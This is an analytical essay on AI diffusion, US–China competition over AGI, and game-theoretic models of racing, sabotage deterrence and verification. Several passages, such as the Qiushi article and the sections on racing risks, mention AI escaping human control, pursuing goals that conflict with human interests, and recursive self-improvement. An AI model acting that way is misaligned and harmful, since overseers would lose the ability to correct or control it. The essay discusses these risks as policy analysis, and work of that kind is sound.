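The Japanese case is the best evidence for Ding's theory. In the 1980s, many Americans expected Japan's success in electronics to make it the leading economy, but that never happened. The British case doesn't help decide between the two theories, because the same country led in both columns. Three cases are also too few to rule out other causes. For example, America had far more land and people than Germany, and Japan suffered a financial crash around 1990. The cases also don't cover a technology that a foreign supplier can switch off remotely. A country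 that used AI everywhere but rented all of it from abroad might be rich but still vulnerable to being cut off.

### Why diffusion takes time

Ding's argument requires diffusion to be slow. If AI spread through every economy within a year, no country could gain much by adopting it sooner. In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who draw on Ding's work, explain why they expect diffusion to take decades. They still expect AI to have large effects, and compare it to electricity.

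They divide the path from research to economic effect into four stages, each with its own delays:

- Researchers develop a new ability, but the field may crowd into one approach and neglect others.
- Companies turn it into a product, which has to be reliable as well as capable. A model that can pass the bar exam still cannot do a lawyer's job.
- People learn to use the product, at human speed.
- Organisations, laws and habits change to take advantage of it.

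Narayanan and Kapoor's example of the last stage is factory electrification. At first, factories replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. Better motors alone would not have brought those gains sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor think the same is true of AI, because many of the obstacles lie outside the technology. American air traffic control, for example, still uses equipment from the middle of the 20th century, although the drawbacks of the delay are well known.

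Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can offer a new feature to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but they may not use it. Almost a year after OpenAI added the first "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. Some gains may cancel out. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write twice as many documents, the lawyers are more productive but the clients are no better off.

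*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that a technology can spread slowly and still be different in kind from earlier ones. That is true, but it does not rebut the claim about speed. A stronger objection is that AI might do some of the work needed to adopt it. An AI agent may be able to rewrite a company's old software and train its staff, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around it. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In September 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to that. Their judgment looks weaker now that AI handles about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development by itself.

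### What the data for 2026 show

AI use is widespread but still light. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* puts the share of people using generative AI at work or at home at 62% in May 2026. Nearly 90% of those users use it every week, but only a quarter use it every day. Some surveys of use at work find growth towards 50% of workers, while one finds a decline. IP Carrier's *NBER Study Finds "No Productivity Impact" from AI So Far* (2026) reports on a survey of firms in four countries, including the United States and Britain but not China. About 70% of firms used AI, but their executives averaged only an hour and a half a week with it, and more than 80% of firms had seen no effect on productivity or employment in three years.

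Evidence on national productivity is less settled. Stanford HAI finds measurable gains in narrow tasks but calls the evidence for whole economies "early and mixed". In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas explains that he had seen no effect in aggregate US productivity data but changed his mind in March after a large upward revision. Mary Daly, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, still considered the effect uncertain in *The AI Moment?* (2026). By November, Furman saw signs of a small gain but thought them debatable (*The AI Boom's Two Engines*, 2026).

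An earlier estimate from Narayanan helps explain why the totals move so little. About 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only for 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, which he estimates raised labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%. This implies that people are about 25% more productive in the hours when they use it. If use spread to half of all work hours over ten years and the gain per hour stayed the same, productivity would rise by 12.5%, or about 1.2% a year. A rival economy that reached only a tenth of work hours would end the decade about 9% behind. Better AI could raise the gain per hour, but at today's level even a large lead in diffusion would shift the balance between two economies slowly.

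Building AI has not made America grow much faster either. Furman simulated the data center boom with the Federal Reserve's economic model and found that it has raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment comes from abroad. Adding the effect of higher share prices brings the figure to 0.6%. The estimate comes from one model and leaves out productivity gains, but it shows that other countries earn part of the money when the leader spends heavily on chips.

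Investors are paying for profits they expect later. The largest data center companies plan to spend $500 billion more than in 2026, according to Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026). The macroeconomists in that survey consider a collapse in AI spending the most likely cause of the next American recession. China's leading AI firms earn far less than OpenAI and Anthropic, but if Chinese manufacturers cut costs by using free models, the savings appear in the manufacturers' accounts, not the labs'.

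So far, the data count against explosive growth in the near term and fit the slow diffusion that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. They are less useful for deciding between Ding's theory and the usual one, because America has the best models and, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, its firms also lead in adoption among the countries covered. Ding told The Wire China that the United States is better than China at spreading important technologies. A better test would come if China's AI+ programme, which promotes AI across the economy, pushed Chinese adoption past America's while Chinese models stayed months behind. Under Ding's theory, China would then gain ground on America.

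## Whether China is racing to AGI

China's AI+ programme fits Ding's theory, since it sets targets for how widely people and companies use AI. Many Americans think Beijing is instead trying to build AGI, and some have called for a new Manhattan Project so that the United States builds it first.

Some Chinese companies are trying to build AGI. But the American case for a crash programme depends on the assumption that the Chinese government has made AGI a national priority and is directing chips, money and people towards building it first. As of December 2026, there is little public evidence of this, but some of the reasons to expect the government to stay out of such a race have weakened.

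### What the plans ask for

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. It called for Chinese AI to keep pace with the world's best by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and lead the world by 2030, when the core AI industry would be worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion at the time) and China would be the world's "primary" centre of AI innovation. The Chinese word for "primary" can also mean "major", and Chinese has no articles, so the goal could be to become the main centre or one of several. The plan is openly competitive on either reading, but China could meet every target in it without anyone building a machine that matches people across most mental tasks.

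The AI+ Initiative, which the State Council issued in August 2025, sets targets for the use of AI. Smart devices, AI agents and similar applications should reach a penetration rate of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, describes the 2030 goal as integrating AI "across 90% of the economy" and remarks that America has nothing like it. The official target sounds easier to meet, because a household that buys a phone with a built-in AI assistant could count towards it even if nobody there works any differently.

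The government's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, mentions AI 52 times by VandeHei's count, about five times as often as its predecessor, and gives computing power its own chapter. The count reflects how much AI matters to Beijing, but not Beijing's goals for it. In its recommendations for the plan, the Communist Party told officials to seize the "commanding heights" of AI's industrial applications. The plan treats general AI as a direction to explore and sets no date or technical standard for achieving it. Chinese officials set precise targets when they want them, as they did with the 70% and 90% figures.

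Provinces, cities and state firms spend money to carry out such plans, so the plans are good evidence of the government's priorities, though they don't rule out a secret project.

### The Chinese term for AGI

The usual Chinese translation of AGI is 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). The last four characters mean "artificial intelligence", and the first two, 通用, mean "general" or "universal". Engineers also use 通用 for a standard part that fits many machines. The whole phrase can therefore mean "general-purpose AI", a system that does many kinds of jobs. This meaning specifies generality but not performance, the two dimensions of Google DeepMind's grid.

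People often cite a sentence from an April 2023 Politburo meeting as proof of a Chinese AGI programme. In it, the Politburo, the party's top leadership, called for attention to the development of 通用人工智能 and to its risks. If the term is translated as "AGI", the sentence means that China's leaders had adopted the goal of human-level machines, but if it is translated as "general-purpose AI", it means that they had noticed ChatGPT, which had come out five months earlier. The second reading fits better with the measures that Beijing's city government published a month later to promote 通用人工智能, which dealt mostly with computing power, training data, large models and their applications.

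The ambitious reading is sometimes correct. Song-Chun Zhu, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, uses the same Chinese phrase for machines that reason and learn as people do. To tell which meaning is intended, a translator has to look at who is speaking and what they then ask for.

### Money and computing power

*China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) uses the official slogan "the government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show" to describe a system in which the state supplies energy, data centers, chips and trained people, and firms use these to compete. Since 2022, a national project has moved computing to western provinces such as Gansu and Guizhou, where land and electricity are cheap. Procurement rules and tax breaks guarantee some demand for domestic chips from Huawei and smaller makers such as Cambricon and Moore Threads. Provincial and city governments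 also compete with one another for talent and invest in the industries they favor.

A national AGI project would probably concentrate these resources, because China has so little of the most important one, computing power. If five Chinese labs equally shared China's 10% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022, and five American companies equally shared America's 72%, each Chinese lab would have 2% of the total and each American company about 14%. Pooling China's share would give a single project five times as much as any one of those labs, but still less than one American company. The real shares are uneven, and much of this computing power is used to serve customers. Still, a government that believed the first country to reach AGI would win permanently would have a strong reason to pool its chips, whereas Beijing has let firms compete for them.

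China also seems willing to go without some foreign chips. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip it can buy under American licences. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes a "paucity of orders" for it as the Chinese try to build their own chips, an effort he thinks is "probably many years behind". A country sprinting to AGI would probably buy every H200 it could get, so the weak orders suggest that China may accept slower progress for a few years to build a secure domestic industry. However, Bessent has a political interest in making the administration's chip policy look harmless, and Chinese labs have been able to rent better chips abroad.

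The evidence from electricity is harder to interpret. VandeHei cites an estimate that China will add almost six times as much generating capacity as the United States over the next five years. The extra capacity would be very useful for training an AGI, but China would also need it for electric cars, factories and ordinary uses of AI.

### What the companies want

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's goal was AGI, and that its problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Zhipu, founded in 2019 by researchers from Tsinghua University, has the same goal.

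Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further at the company's cloud conference in September 2025. He called AGI a certainty and only a starting point, with superintelligence as the final goal, and laid out three stages:

- AI learns from people by absorbing the knowledge they have written down.
- AI assists people by using tools and acting in the world. Wu thought the industry had reached this stage.
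- AI improves itself and surpasses people. For this it would need raw data from the physical world, and the ability to refine its own training.

The last stage amounts to recursive self-improvement, so the roadmap resembles those of the American labs. It is also a sales pitch, since Alibaba rents out the computing power each stage would require. Wu expected the company's data centers to use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022, which means growth of about 26% a year. That is fast for a cloud business but far short of a wartime mobilisation.

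Chinese labs now discuss self-improvement as a practical matter. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist considers recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". His impression is that Chinese AI companies increasingly believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. Wu's speech is an exception to this pattern.

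Zhu and some other Chinese scientists doubt that language models will lead to AGI. They think a machine needs a body, or at least a simulated one, to learn how objects and people behave. In 2024 Zhu's institute presented Tong Tong, a virtual child that sets its own small tasks, such as tidying up. If these scientists are right, America's lead in language models is less important than it looks, and China's lead in robots is more important. Their view also makes it harder to tell who is racing, because someone who shares it could see a subsidy for factory robots as AGI policy, while someone who expects AGI to come from language models would see only industrial policy.

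These are the companies' aims, not the Chinese government's. OpenAI pursued AGI for years without it becoming US policy. Companies and government are somewhat more closely linked in China, where several city governments have invested in Zhipu, but cities also back its rivals.

### The case that China is not racing

In The Wire China in 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who also worked on the documentary history of America's AI race story, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, made the fullest case that China was not racing to AGI. They found that most of China's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon and thought current methods were promising but probably inadequate. China's top leaders had not made AGI a national target, and it was unclear whether they wanted it. They wanted AI to help move the economy away from low-cost exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of a project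 like the Manhattan Project. They concluded that American companies were racing each other to AGI and using the threat of Chinese AGI to justify it.

The Five-Year Plan, published after their essay, supports their account of the government's priorities, as do China's domestic problems. VandeHei lists a population that has shrunk for four years in a row and youth unemployment of 19%. Robots could make up for missing workers, but a machine that did every job would leave even more young people unemployed, and the party has reason to fear their anger.

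The party also fears losing political control. In September, Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, listed six major risks from AI. He put threats to "political security, institutional security, and ideological security" first (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). This fear may make the government hesitate to build AGI, which would be much harder to control than the chatbots it already worries will spread rumours.

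Kyle Chan, a specialist in Chinese industrial policy, argues in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* that Chinese developers are racing along other lines of progress, partly because of Beijing's priorities and partly because of constraints on their industry. The constraints are a less reassuring explanation than the leaders' aims. If a chip shortage keeps Chinese labs from spending as much on training as OpenAI does, they might behave quite differently once Huawei could supply enough chips.

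The claim about sceptical advisers is the most outdated, because it describes opinions formed before the advances of 2026. Scepticism has not disappeared, though. In October, ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) summarised an article by the scholar Jiang Yuhao in a Chinese policy journal. Jiang argued that AI had raised productivity very little outside the technology industry, and that current models could handle only work that people can break down into explicit, repetitive steps. His point about productivity agrees with most of the American data, but his point about explicit steps is hard to reconcile with the new proofs that AI systems have found.

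### The case that it is, or soon could be

The best case that China is racing to AGI rests on the known aims and abilities of its companies and government, not on a hidden Manhattan Project. Chinese companies want AGI and are perhaps half a year behind the leaders. The government is building the power stations, chip factories and data centers an AGI project would use, and it can redirect an industry faster than Washington can. In 2023 Zhu urged it to do so for AGI, which he compared to "two bombs, one satellite", the program that gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite in the 1960s and 1970s. Beijing has not adopted his proposal, but the earlier program is a precedent for such a project.

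Security officials have given China reasons to race, and hearing their warnings often may persuade its leaders that they must not come second. According to the consultancy Trivium China (2026), an April article by Chen in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's leading theory journal, listed the great-power contest over technology as one of six kinds of threat to China, alongside espionage and terrorism. It also cited the use of AI to choose targets and run combat operations in the war with Iran. In September, Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities, though he did not accuse anyone of using them against China.

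China might also be pursuing AGI by letting American companies pay for the expensive discoveries, copying them within months and then putting them to use faster. VandeHei thinks that if China caught up, it would be much better placed to spread AI through its society immediately. On this view, the AI+ targets prepare China for the contest. But this strategy only works if the gap stays small. A government that expected an intelligence explosion to make a lead of a few months permanent would not choose to be behind when it began. China's present policy therefore suggests that its leaders do not expect such an explosion, or did not when they set the policy.

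### The *Qiushi* article

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi* published a warning about an "intelligence explosion" in which, according to jacquesthibs' summary of the article, AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, considers it the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

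Translation is a problem here too, because some Chinese readers take *Qiushi*'s phrase, 智能爆发, more loosely as a "burst" of intelligence. Chinese has a more literal word for an explosion, 爆炸. The warning about human survival is less ambiguous. It also contradicts VandeHei's claim in September that China "doesn't get spooled up" about rogue AI. So does The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), which reported the same month that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers describe.

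The article may express only the journal's own view, and it does not call for slowing down. Belief in an intelligence explosion also does not settle what a government should do, since Leopold Aschenbrenner treats the prospect as a reason to get there first and safety campaigners treat it as a reason to stop. But the idea has appeared in the party's main theory journal, so it is not safe to assume that Chinese leaders have never considered it.

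### "Joint guardrails" in Shenzhen

Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. On 20 November Trump told reporters that the two "agree that we’re going to do some joint guardrails" for AI. Bessent added that they had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. That is broader than Biden and Xi's November 2024 agreement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

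Trump changed his position quickly. In September he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said China felt the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported the same day that officials from the two countries were already discussing guardrails. In China's account of the September talks, described in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi offered to continue the dialogue and to prevent the misuse of AI jointly. By the end of the visit, the leaders had agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

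The Chinese account of the November meeting is much less detailed than Trump's. In the official report (Yang and Wang, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, 2026), Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The report does not mention joint guardrails or military decisions. Ordoñez (*Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026) found few concrete outcomes, and Udinmwen (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026) pointed out that neither government had explained how the military understanding would work.

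CBS News reports that, according to the White House, Trump and Xi had agreed in September to call AI "super intelligence". In Yang and Wang's report, Xi still uses the ordinary Chinese term for AI, while Trump proposes more cooperation on 超级智能 ("superintelligence"), as well as on farm goods and energy. Chinese has no capital letters to mark the phrase as a name, and 超级智能 is also the title of the Chinese edition of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. A Chinese reader could therefore conclude that Trump had offered to work with China on machines more intelligent than humans.

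The talks are weak evidence on whether China is racing, because rivals often negotiate. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control treaties while they kept improving their missiles. Bessent said the understanding had nothing to do with the competition for AI supremacy, in which he wants American labs to keep their lead. A rule about who may order an attack also does not limit what either country builds.

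### How to recognise a state race

Much of the evidence people cite that China is racing to AGI would exist even if it were not. A country that only wanted a strong AI industry would also build data centers, subsidise chips and have ambitious company founders. The useful evidence is whatever a state race to AGI would produce but ordinary industrial competition would not.

| Observation | State race to AGI | Broad industrial competition | December 2026 |
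|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the best chips | one or two national projects | many firms and local governments | many firms (Yu) |
| Foreign chips on sale | China buys all it can | China accepts delay to build its own | few H200 orders (Bessent) |
| Official targets | a level of ability, probably with a date | rates of use, size of industry | rates of use |
| Leading models | kept secret | released to win users | many are open-weight |
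| Top researchers | moved into a joint programme | rival companies compete for them | no public sign of a joint programme |

The row on leading models may be the most informative. Releasing a model's weights helps a company win users and helps China spread its technology abroad, but it makes little sense for a government that expects a few months' lead to decide the future. A lab might still keep a better model for itself. It might also stop releasing weights because it needs revenue, so a change in this row would be stronger evidence of a race if the best chips moved to a single project at the same time.

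The better China could hide a joint project, the weaker the lack of a visible one is as evidence against a state race. Suppose someone initially considers a state race and broad competition equally likely. If a state race had an 80% chance of producing a visible joint project by now, and broad competition a 10% chance, then finding none lowers the probability of a state race from 50% to about 18%. If secrecy cut the 80% to 40%, the probability would fall only to 40%. These numbers are illustrative, but a large project would be hard to conceal. Its data centers would need as much power as a city, satellites could photograph them, and hundreds of well-known researchers would have to stop publishing or leave their companies.

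## Whether a state gains by racing

A government that expects superintelligence to bring lasting dominance still has to decide whether to race for it, which means putting speed ahead of caution to get there first. Speed raises the chance of winning, but also the chance of a disaster that would harm the winner too. Researchers study this choice with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

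### Trading safety for speed

Later researchers have built on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman), which was circulated at Oxford in 2013 and published in a journal in 2016. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so taking more precautions slows a team down. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, and if it doesn't, the result is a disaster.

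A team scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team scores 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. At enmity 0 the team does not care who wins, and at enmity 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that gives it the highest expected score, given what the others choose. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas for capability that also ranges from 0 to 1.

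| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

As expected, more teams and more hostility increase the danger. Less obviously, so does knowledge. Suppose everyone knows that the leader is ahead by 0.2. The runner-up will cut its precautions to overtake, unless the leader has already cut its own enough to make overtaking not worth the risk. At enmity 1, the highest safety level that deters the runner-up is 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. At enmity 0.5 that level rises to 0.4, and with a lead of 0.5 the leader could be completely safe.

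In this model, the loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 have a downside, because each lab can see from them how close the other is. But Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement would need.

The percentages are not forecasts, because the scale for capability is arbitrary. In the model, a disaster is also never worse than losing to the most hated rival, which is a strange assumption if the disaster is human extinction.

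### Four situations

Roussel and colleagues dropped that assumption in May 2026. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause, and the results depend on four quantities:

- The capability gap is how far one state is ahead.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W. At W = 1 the loser gets nothing. At W = 0.7 it keeps 0.3, perhaps because it shares in new medicines.
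- The cost of lost control, C, has no upper limit. A catastrophe is worth −C to both states, whoever caused it.
- Technological uncertainty covers whether anyone can build superintelligence and what it would take. More uncertainty makes the winner harder to predict and reduces the benefit of racing.

Roussel and colleagues put the chance that a racing state causes a catastrophe if it wins at 15%. They base this figure on surveys, including one of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on that scale. The surveys did not cover the case of a racing state, so 15% is a rough guess. A state that "pauses" takes full precautions and accepts that they slow it down, but it can still win, so the term is slightly misleading.

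| Situation | Best choices | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | both states race | low C, especially if the states are evenly matched |
| Trust | each state does what the other does | intermediate C |
| Safe Harmony | both states pause | very high C |
| Subversion | the leader pauses and the laggard races | a wide gap and moderate C |

Subversion is the least familiar of these. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states behaved alike, the loser gets nothing, and C is 2. With the uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues use in one of their charts, the leader should pause even if the laggard races, because the leader would still win 62% of the time. The laggard should race, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. If America's lead were that large, it could pause and still probably win, but its pause would not stop China from racing.

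### A worked example

Suppose, with hypothetical numbers, that two equally capable states each choose whether to race or pause. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −C. The winner causes a catastrophe 15% of the time if it raced and never if it paused. If both states make the same choice, each wins half the time, but if only one races, it wins 90% of the time.

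| One state | Its rival | Chance that the first state wins safely | Chance of catastrophe | Expected value to the first state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pauses | pauses | 50% | 0% | 0.5 |
| races | pauses | 90% × 85% = 76.5% | 90% × 15% = 13.5% | 0.765 − 0.135C |
| pauses | races | 10% | 90% × 15% = 13.5% | 0.1 − 0.135C |
| races | races | 50% × 85% = 42.5% | 15% | 0.425 − 0.15C |

If the rival pauses, racing raises the chance of a safe win by 26.5 percentage points and the chance of catastrophe by 13.5. Racing is then worthwhile only if C, the harm of a catastrophe relative to the benefit of a safe win, is below about 2 (0.265/0.135).

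If the rival races, pausing lowers the chance of a safe win by 32.5 percentage points. It lowers the chance of catastrophe by only 1.5 percentage points, because the rival will probably win and may cause the catastrophe anyway. Pausing is therefore better only if 0.015C is more than 0.325, which means C is above about 22.

Each state should therefore race if the value is below 2 and pause if it is above 22, whatever the other does. Between 2 and 22, each does best by matching its rival.

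These limits depend heavily on how much speed a state gains by skipping precautions. If a state racing against a pausing rival won 68% of the time instead of 90%, the limits would fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. A government that thinks precautions take little time doesn't need to fear catastrophe nearly as much to choose them.

The example leaves out the money that intermediate AI systems earn. Roussel and colleagues mention a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon that includes these returns. Including them makes a pause more expensive, because a state that stops also gives up the profits from each intermediate system.

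### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

When C is below 2, the example is a prisoner's dilemma: each state does better by racing whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had paused. At C = 1, both states race and get 0.275 each, although both would get 0.5 if they paused. A promise to pause is unreliable because each state gains by breaking it. When C is between 2 and 22, the example is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. Each state prefers to pause if the other pauses, but will race if it expects the other to race.

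Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race between two countries to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They start from the racers' belief that superintelligence could overwhelm a great power's armed forces. If so, losing control of it would be disastrous, rivals would have reason to attack before it was finished, and whoever commanded it could seize power at home. Both countries should therefore prefer that nobody build it.

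Katzke and Futerman's argument depends on what restraint means. They assume that a state regards being at a rival's mercy as a worst case, like human extinction. In the worked example, that would make C equal to 0, and both states would race. Katzke and Futerman reach a different answer because under their kind of restraint nobody builds superintelligence, so nobody ends up at a rival's mercy. A state that valued today's balance of power at 0.9 would not give it up for an 85% chance of a safe victory, but one that was losing ground or hoped to remake the world might value the present much less.

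*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts from a prisoner's dilemma and revises it in three steps. Only the order of the numbers in each row matters.

| Stage of the argument | Neither races | Race alone | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racers' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A race is more dangerous than they think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
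| Cooperation brings benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Much of the paper is about the danger of a race, but that danger does not change the best choice in this table, because racing alone still beats mutual restraint by 4 to 3. Doubts about dominance produce a tie, and only the benefits of cooperation turn the game into a trust dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not estimate how likely that cooperation is. They also take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, although in every row the answer would be to race too. They argue instead that no rival is certain to race, and that racing makes a rival more likely to do so.

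### Three risks of a race

Rendall and colleagues argue in an October 2026 paper that a race would expose the United States to the risks of defeat, war and loss of control.

A country that races could lose, because at most one country can win. If China is not yet trying to reach superintelligence first, American talk of a race could lead it to start, creating the competitor America feared.

A race could lead to war in several ways. Automated weapons leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a country falling behind might let machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so both sides might expect to win, particularly if one does not know that the other has already hacked its systems. Many of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, which is already a possible cause of war between America and China.

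A state might also attack its rival's AI programme before the rival could use it. Rendall and colleagues are cautious about how likely this is, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and will hesitate to bomb a nuclear power over data centres. They think an attack would be most likely if a rival were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. Katzke and Futerman add that good security would stop spies from helping the rival keep up, but would also give the rival more reason to attack.

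Loss of control is the risk that earlier arms races did not have. A race takes time and staff away from safety research and encourages secrecy, and the least cautious competitor may decide the outcome for everyone. Supporters of racing often answer that safety researchers need advanced models to study, so slowing development would slow safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if racing doubles the pace, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. A test that finds a danger is also of little use if the lab can't stop without losing the race.

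OpenAI's delay of GPT-6 Astra in August shows that a lab can pause for a test even while competing hard. But the delay was short, and OpenAI did not believe that a rival was about to gain permanent control of the world.

Even if AI obeyed its owners, a state that won the race would still face other dangers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list four: an owner could use obedient AI to seize power, rivals could start a preventive war, a series of disruptions could bring down society, and people could gradually hand over control because competition rewards it. As an illustration, if these four and disobedient AI each had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 23%.

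### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose to discourage racing by threatening to sabotage any state that tries it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project. They might begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centers.

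The proposal responds to leaders who fear defeat more than catastrophe. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that similar thinking could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control. For such officials C is close to 0, and warnings about rogue machines will not stop them, though they might still fear losing their data centers.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists precedents for the sabotage: the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, the Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's, and American hacking of North Korea's. They are not very encouraging as precedents for deterrence, since all three countries started their programmes anyway and North Korea built a bomb.

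Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, argue that the comparison with nuclear weapons fails. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim usually knows who launched it and can almost certainly retaliate. AI progresses in small steps, none of which obviously justifies an attack. A rival may not see what is happening inside a laboratory, and the developer can rebuild a wrecked data center or move its work elsewhere. The threat of sabotage may also not be believable. A 2018 American nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China would risk nuclear war by carrying out its threat.

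A commenter defending the paper replied that thousands of AI systems doing AI research without people would be a visible line, and that crossing it would probably take months, giving rivals time to notice and act. The line is harder to see than the commenter suggests. AI took over about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development within months, and outsiders know this only because the company disclosed it. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also identifies as crucial the assumption that rivals can detect dangerous progress and stop it in time, since deterrence works only if they can.

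To deter racing, sabotage also has to leave the racing state worse off than if it had never raced. If it only made the two states even again, the racing state would lose nothing by trying. So the threat must include further damage, and more damage brings a greater risk of war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cannot say whether deterrence or an open race is more likely to end in nuclear war. They expect deterrence to work only for a time, because better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers do without the huge data centers that missiles can hit.

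Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. If so, states will be tempted to sabotage their rivals whether or not anyone adopts the deterrence doctrine. That is a good reason to talk to China and agree in advance on what would provoke an attack, even if the threats prove too weak to prevent a race.

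### Cheating and verification

The most common argument for racing is that China would cheat on any agreement to stop. In the worked example, a state that puts C above 2 has no wish to cheat, because cheating risks a catastrophe that it fears more than it wants to win. But the two states may not fear catastrophe equally, and one unworried government is enough to start a race. If America puts C at 10 and China puts it at 1, China will race whatever America does, and America's best reply is to race too.

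A state can have good reason to pause without being certain that its rival will too. At C = 10, pausing is the better choice if the chance that the rival also pauses is above about 14%. At C = 3, that chance must be above about 67%. Katzke and Futerman make the same point without these numbers, arguing that the more both sides fear a race, the less reliable their inspections have to be.

Even imperfect inspections are hard to arrange. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who explain that arms control is rare because inspectors have to see enough to confirm that a country is keeping its promise without learning its military secrets. According to related work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, this is easiest when a weapon looks different from civilian technology and is not in use throughout the economy.

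Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general fails both conditions, but they think a superintelligence project would meet them. It would need enormous data centers that satellites can photograph, and no economy depends on superintelligence, because it does not exist yet.

Katzke and Futerman are too optimistic about telling such a project apart from ordinary business. Satellite images can reveal a data center but not whether its chips are being used to serve customers or to train the next model. Frontier labs do both, sometimes with models they have not released. Inspectors would also need whistleblowers, outside auditors or monitoring devices on the chips, all of which they suggest. Trump announced "joint guardrails" after meeting Xi in November, without a public plan for checking them.

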